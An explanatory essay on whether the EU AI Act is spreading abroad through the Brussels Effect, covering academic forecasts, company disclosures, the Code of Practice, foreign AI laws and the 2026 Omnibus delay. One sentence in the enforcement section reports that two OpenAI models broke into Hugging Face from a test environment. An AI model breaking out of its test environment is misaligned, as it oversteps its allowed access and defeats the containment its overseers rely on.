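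Credit scoring and government uses seemed unlikely to produce much of a Brussels Effect. Credit checks are mostly a national or regional business, and governments prefer to buy systems for tasks such as border control from domestic suppliers. If no company sells the same system inside and outside the EU, none will apply the EU's rules abroad. The predicted effect was also limited overall, because the Commission estimated that high-risk systems would make up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for only some of them.

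Engler was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that the chatbot rule would spread, although he is usually cited as the sceptic. He thought most websites would tell all visitors that they were talking to an AI, because adding a notice is easy. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that showing the notice only to Europeans would be almost as easy. Many websites already show cookie banners mainly to visitors in the EU, which supports their caution. Because *L* and *D* are both close to zero, the outcome depends on whether people elsewhere come to expect the notice.

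The Act's prohibitions were even less likely to spread through companies, because a firm can withdraw a banned product from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

General-purpose AI models are harder to judge. The Commission's draft set no duties for them, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected a Brussels Effect for some if the final law required changes to their training. Almada and Radu considered it especially hard to offer different versions of these models in different markets. Few companies can afford to train one, smaller developers build on those models, and even a large company might find a separate European version too expensive. Crum counters that AI lacks the network effects of social media, since customers can replace one model with another and developers tailor applications to each market.

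These two arguments are compatible. An American company could sell one hiring tool in Europe and another in the United States, with both running on the same model. EU rules for hiring tools would then change only the European tool, while any changes the Act required to the model would reach users in both places.

### Would other governments copy the Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a de jure Brussels Effect likely for parts of the Act. They describe four ways in which it could happen:

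- A government copies the Act as a blueprint because it expects the rules to serve its own aims. They thought this most plausible in smaller countries that have no large AI companies to oppose it.
- The EU promotes its approach in multilateral bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and in talks with other governments.
- Companies that already follow the EU's rules everywhere lobby for them at home. This is the de facto channel.
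- The EU makes trade or other benefits conditional on similar laws. They thought this implausible for AI at the time, because the Act was unlikely to contain clauses that reward countries for equivalent rules.

Of the channels through which EU rules could enter foreign law, only the de facto channel is the lobbying step in Bradford's theory, in which companies that already follow EU rules press their own governments to adopt them. Siegmann and Anderljung could find just one EU law, a scheme for environmental management and auditing, for which anyone had demonstrated this effect. Their forecast for foreign legislation therefore rests mainly on the appeal of the EU's text and on diplomacy. If many countries copied the Act, that would support the forecast but would not show that markets had caused the copying.

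Siegmann and Anderljung expected the Brussels Effect to outweigh any "Washington Effect" or "Beijing Effect". The United States was unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU's for companies to adopt. China might be stricter on private companies, but many international firms already made separate products for the Chinese market. Chinese rules could still spread through exports or to governments that shared the Communist Party's aims. They also thought China, which had often used EU laws as models, was more likely than the American federal government to borrow from the Act.

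Engler thought the EU could require rules for AI in products, but he doubted that it could write them alone, even where they spread. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones. American makers of medical devices, Japanese makers of robotic arms, and their governments can influence the standards through these bodies.

Crum develops this into a different account of how AI rules spread. Experimentalist governance, a theory by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, describes governments that face the same problem and do not know what will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies selectively. Crum argues that the AI Act fits this description because it mostly lays down procedures and leaves the standards for later. It also divides supervision between national authorities, which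 mainly oversee high-risk systems, and a central AI Office in the Commission, which oversees general-purpose models. Crum thinks other countries are unlikely to copy all of a law built this way, though they may adopt parts of it, such as the prohibitions.

This account of legislation is plausible but hard to test, because experimentalism allows countries' rules either to converge or to stay different. Crum treats experimentalism and the Brussels Effect as points on a spectrum. The clearest evidence for experimentalism would be the EU changing its own rules because of what it had learned from other countries, since the Brussels Effect concerns only the EU's influence on others.

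### When copying the Act weakens EU policy

Almada and Radu expected a limited Brussels Effect but thought it could damage the EU's own aims. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the Act on its power to regulate the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Calculating risk under those methods means multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity, which works less well for a loss of dignity, or for many small intrusions that become serious only when they add up, than for a machine that might injure someone. Providers and private standards bodies also have to turn broad legal principles into software requirements, and may misinterpret them.

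If the Act becomes a global standard, these weaknesses will spread with it. A company abroad may assume that a system built to EU standards respects people's rights and never look for harms the standards don't cover. Foreign legislators can avoid the problem, since most are free to protect rights directly. But Almada and Radu warn that countries short of technical expertise may copy the EU instead.

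Their main example is an AI treaty that the Council of Europe was drafting. This human rights organisation is separate from the EU and had 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. The draft set out general principles such as equality, dignity and privacy, which could have made up for the Act's weaknesses. But the EU told the Commission to negotiate for a treaty compatible with the Act. Almada and Radu feared that the EU would weaken an agreement that could have spread EU values better than the Act.

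How much harm this would do depends on what countries would have adopted otherwise. A country with no AI rules that copied the Act would still gain some protection. Almada and Radu also mention a Brazilian bill that proposed individual rights, so a country that borrows from the EU can still go beyond product safety. Their argument is strongest for the treaty, where the EU was pressing other governments to accept its approach, but they acknowledge that this was multilateral negotiation and not a Brussels Effect.

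### What Bradford predicted

Bradford made her own forecast in *Digital Empires*, before the EU had agreed the final text of the AI Act. "Artificial intelligence may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect," she wrote in a passage that Crum quotes. By Crum's account, she expected the European model to prevail over the American one in the democratic world, and the Chinese model to gain ground elsewhere. Crum notes that the book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model, so it does not cover the products that soon dominated the debate.

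Bradford's essay *The Race to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, argued that the EU might shape AI worldwide even if no other government copied its law. She predicted that developers who trained their algorithms on European data would have to follow the Act outside Europe too, or build new algorithms without that data. This part of her forecast does not match the law. The Act applies when a provider puts a system on the EU market or its output is used in the EU, regardless of the data used to train it. A company that uses European data but serves only Americans is outside its scope.

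She also pointed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who threatened in May 2023 to withdraw ChatGPT from the EU and took the threat back within days. His reversal suggests that the European market was too valuable for OpenAI to give up, but it doesn't show whether the company would apply EU rules elsewhere.

Bradford thought some governments would prefer American-style voluntary guidance to Europe's rules, and that authoritarian governments would still want Chinese surveillance technology. But she thought generative AI might make China's approach less attractive, because censorship limited the data available for training and China was behind the United States. The success of the Chinese model DeepSeek, which Crum discusses, has since weakened that argument.

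Bradford also suggested that the United States might move closer to the EU, because public and expert support for regulation was growing, Washington might rather write rules with the EU than have them arrive through the Brussels Effect, and both sides were worried about China. She warned that lobbying and a dysfunctional Congress could prevent this. By August 2025, Bradford (2025) was describing an "American retreat from A.I. governance" and urging Europe to lead without the United States, in an opinion article carried by *The Salt Lake Tribune*.

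## What the AI Act has changed outside Europe by late 2026

By December 2026 the AI Act's prohibitions, its duties for general-purpose AI models and its transparency rules applied, but its high-risk duties did not, which limits any test of the forecasts. Siegmann and Anderljung's best case was medical devices, and AI in those devices does not have to meet the high-risk duties until August 2028. Until then nobody can observe whether manufacturers will sell the EU version elsewhere. The evidence so far comes from company disclosures, the developers of large AI models and foreign legislation.

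### Companies that cite the Act

In July 2026 the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of AI disclosures by 2,973 companies. Of the companies that cited the AI Act, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this a Brussels Effect that was "not yet broad-based" but visible where market incentives were strongest, according to Hajdari's Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

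The 47% is a share of a small group. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a fuller report on the same dataset, found that only 13% of companies said they followed any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the AI Act. That makes about 205 companies, or 7% of the sample, and about 96 of them would be outside the EU. (The report also prints 28.7% for the share with a framework, but its text says that nearly nine in ten companies had none, which fits the lower figure.)

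The sample also contains many more companies from outside the EU than from inside it. At most 676 are from the EU, since that is the total for Europe excluding the United Kingdom. That means at least 16% of the EU companies in the sample cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the others.

The foundation used a language model to read each company's public documents and record only explicit statements, and analysts spot-checked at least a tenth of the results. This method misses companies that comply without saying so, and it counts companies that cite the Act but do little else and may still sell the same software. Only 12.4% of the whole sample reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

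The Act also binds foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, so a foreign headquarters doesn't show that a company follows the Act by choice. If a recruiter runs CV-screening software in Texas and sends the ranking to a client in Madrid, the Act can apply to the software's provider even if it never sold a copy in Europe. According to the subheading of the Euronews article, nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but the article's text contradicts this.

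American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34 firms, and more than half of those are in information technology. Bradford's theory would predict this, since such firms often have European customers, but the Act's extraterritorial scope could also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the firms also meet the Act's requirements in products they sell only outside Europe, which the published findings don't cover.

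### What the model developers signed

General-purpose AI models should offer a better test, because their providers' duties have applied since August 2025. To help providers comply, independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models only, safety and security. Providers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

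Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. TechInformed noted that the early signatories included no Chinese developers, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has joined since.

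Chinese developers may be absent because they have so little of the European market. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots get more than 95% of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones 0.03%. It was written for ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much EU technology regulation. Chinese developers are in a similar position to the American carmakers that ignored the EU's recycling rules because they sold almost nothing in Europe.

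The American companies have much more at stake. Nagrath complains that the EU calculates its maximum fines from a company's whole turnover. Nagrath gives Microsoft's turnover as $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, when the company projected AI revenue of $13 billion a year. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or nearly two thirds of that AI revenue. The risk of such a fine gives Microsoft a strong reason to comply in Europe.

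But signing the code mainly helps a company meet duties it already has there. Whether people elsewhere benefit depends on the measure. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and fixes what it finds, the fix reaches everyone who uses that model. Anyone can read a public summary of the training data. Documents that a developer gives to the EU's AI Office don't directly help customers outside the EU.

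Even the safety testing is hard to attribute to the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks before the code existed, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one. Bradford suggested in August 2025 that signing the code could help companies "streamline their policies around the world". That is a plausible motive, but the signatures don't show that any company changed its practice outside Europe because of the code.

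Compliance inside Europe was also incomplete. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that larger providers had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Labelling AI-generated content may be a better example of a de facto effect. Since August 2026, AI-generated images, audio and video have had to carry marks that software can detect. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on transparency, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). OpenAI is one of them and uses two marking systems, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Images spread across borders quickly, so marking all of them may be simpler than predicting which will reach the EU. However,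 systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to measure what companies do outside Europe.

### Products that Europeans did not get

Some companies have responded to EU rules by keeping products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple withheld Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act. It released them there in spring 2025. Meta withheld versions of its Llama models that could process both images and text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation.

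Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so they are weak evidence about that law. But they show that companies can treat Europe separately when they want to. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article optimistic about the Act's influence, concedes that some American firms have made Europe-only versions of their products.

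Bradford now expects more of this. After the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, she told the technology consultancy Sogeti in an interview that companies used to apply the toughest standard everywhere to keep things simple, but that this standard "might earn them punishment elsewhere". In terms of the earlier worked example, American hostility to EU rules raises *L*, the loss from selling the EU version elsewhere, so a firm may split its product even though the engineering has not changed.

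### What other governments adopted

In an August 2025 essay for The New York Times, Bradford wrote that South Korea had "passed a version of the A.I. Act". The comparison below shows how closely South Korea's law resembles the Act. It also includes the Senate-approved version of Brazil's bill and Japan's much lighter law.

| | EU | South Korea | Brazil (Senate bill) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
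| Stage reached | In force since August 2024, duties start in stages | In force since January 2026 | Senate approved it in December 2024 | In force since September 2025 |
| Banned uses | Yes | None | Yes | None |
| Strictest category | High-risk systems | "High-impact" systems, for example in hiring, lending and health care | High-risk systems | None |
| Special duties for powerful models | Presumed above 10^25 training calculations | Above 10^26 | For models with systemic risk | None |
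| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 50 million reais or 2% of turnover | None |

South Korea's AI law adopts the idea that riskier uses need stricter rules and requires labels on AI-generated content, but it leaves out the EU's bans. Its highest fine would matter little to a large company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also contains many measures to promote the Korean AI industry. Calling it "a version" of the AI Act is defensible for its categories but not for its penalties.

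Brazil's bill is closer to the European model and in places goes further. It would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation, challenge a decision and ask for human review, and make developers pay for copyrighted works they use in training.

Few other countries have followed the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, identified Peru as the only country with laws that echoed the Act, and found similar frameworks in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. Vietnam has since adopted a similar law, which dates from December 2025 and grades AI systems by risk.

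Japan deliberately took a different course. Kamath and Teevan note in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, a briefing for the European think tank ECDPM, that the Japanese government says it wants to "avoid excessive regulation". Japan relied for years on non-binding guidelines, and its 2025 law asks companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties.

American states have taken different approaches. California's law on the largest models requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements overlap with the safety chapter of the EU's code, but the law does not cover hiring software or credit scoring. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination was closer to the AI Act because it created duties for "high-risk" systems.

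Governments have been equally selective about other EU digital laws. Kamath and Teevan report that Brazil dropped a bill modelled on the Digital Markets Act after widespread criticism, then drew on Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom for a new one. India's privacy law is stricter than the GDPR in one respect, because companies can't rely on their own "legitimate interests" to process personal data without consent. This selectiveness fits Crum's experimentalist account better than the idea of a single standard. Where a law resembles the EU's, as in South Korea, the resemblance is not evidence that exporters lobbied for it.

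### Why the EU postponed its own rules

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation, amended the AI Act in 2026. It postponed the duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

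The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the standards bodies had not finished writing the European technical standards. Companies are supposed to use these standards to show that their high-risk systems comply. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, and set final deadlines in case these came late.

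European industry had also demanded the delay, according to Kamath and Teevan. Three months before the proposal, Bradford wrote that a growing number of European companies and lawmakers wanted to relax the rules. They could cite a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, which named onerous regulation as an obstacle to innovation. But 127 civil society organisations called the wider package of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

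The American government pushed in the same direction. Velliet (2026), in a study for the French institute IFRI, describes a systematic campaign by the second Trump administration to deregulate technology in Europe as well as at home. Vice President Vance called the AI Act "excessive", and the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code of Practice. In an August 2025 social media post, reproduced in Brookings' *Donald Trump’s digital mercantilism*, Trump promised to stand up to countries that "attack" American technology companies.

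The most explicit American threat, however, concerned other laws. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova report for CEPA that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on changes to the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content. The Omnibus changed neither law. Lutnick also made these demands after the Commission had published its proposal, so they can't have caused it. Earlier American pressure may well have contributed, but there is more direct evidence that European companies asked for this particular delay and got it.

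In Bradford's theory, the delay mainly weakens the EU's preference for strict rules. The European market is no smaller, and European consumers still cannot move away from it. But a company deciding whether to redesign a hiring tool for the whole world must now consider that the EU might soften or postpone the rule again. It also has 16 more months to find a cheap way to keep two versions.

The late standards are one sign that regulatory capacity was already a problem. According to Gao, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which authority would be their contact point for supervising the market, although the deadline was August 2025. These national authorities will have to enforce most of the high-risk rules.

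Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the legal power to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

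### Is the Brussels Effect fading?

Allison and Rugova think a "Washington Pull" is drawing Europe towards the more permissive American approach. Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, gives a reason unrelated to American pressure why EU rules may not spread. Many governments want national AI models, trained on their own languages and run under their own data rules. If a country's hospitals and ministries buy from a domestic developer with no European customers, no company brings EU rules into that market.

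Bradford has moved some way towards this view. In April 2025 she warned in Foreign Affairs that Europe could "lose what makes it great", by which, she told Sogeti, she meant its commitment to protecting users' rights and a fair digital market. She was more confident that August, when she argued in the New York Times that the Brussels Effect could "at least partly" hold for AI and described Europe as adamant that its digital rules were not up for negotiation. The Commission proposed the Omnibus three months later. In the Sogeti interview Bradford, who now also advises European leaders on technological sovereignty, said that "the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us". She worried that revising the AI Act so soon would damage the EU's credibility while other governments were still drafting their own laws.

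Bradford misjudged European politics in August 2025, but her change of view doesn't contradict the theory, because a regulator that loses the will to make strict rules no longer meets all five conditions.

Kamath and Teevan argue that the Brussels Effect is evolving into a partnership rather than declining. They want the EU to develop open technical standards with India, Brazil and Japan, and see a model in the digital identity wallet that EU countries are due to introduce around the end of 2026. This is mostly a proposal for what the EU should do next. If it succeeded, the result would not be a Brussels Effect, because the partners would have negotiated the rules together.

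More of the evidence fits the Thomson Reuters Foundation's view that the effect continues where market incentives are strong. American developers with large European sales signed the Code of Practice, while Chinese developers with almost no sales there did not. But this shows only that the EU can make foreign companies take its law seriously in Europe. The Brussels Times article predicts that these companies will find it safer and cheaper to use the Act as a global benchmark, but it gives no example of a company changing a product outside Europe for that reason.

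Some of the EU's critics also think its influence persists. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism" towards poorer countries. It says EU-style rules raise costs there and make it harder for local firms to compete with Western ones. Its prominent examples from technology are the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which all predate the AI Act.
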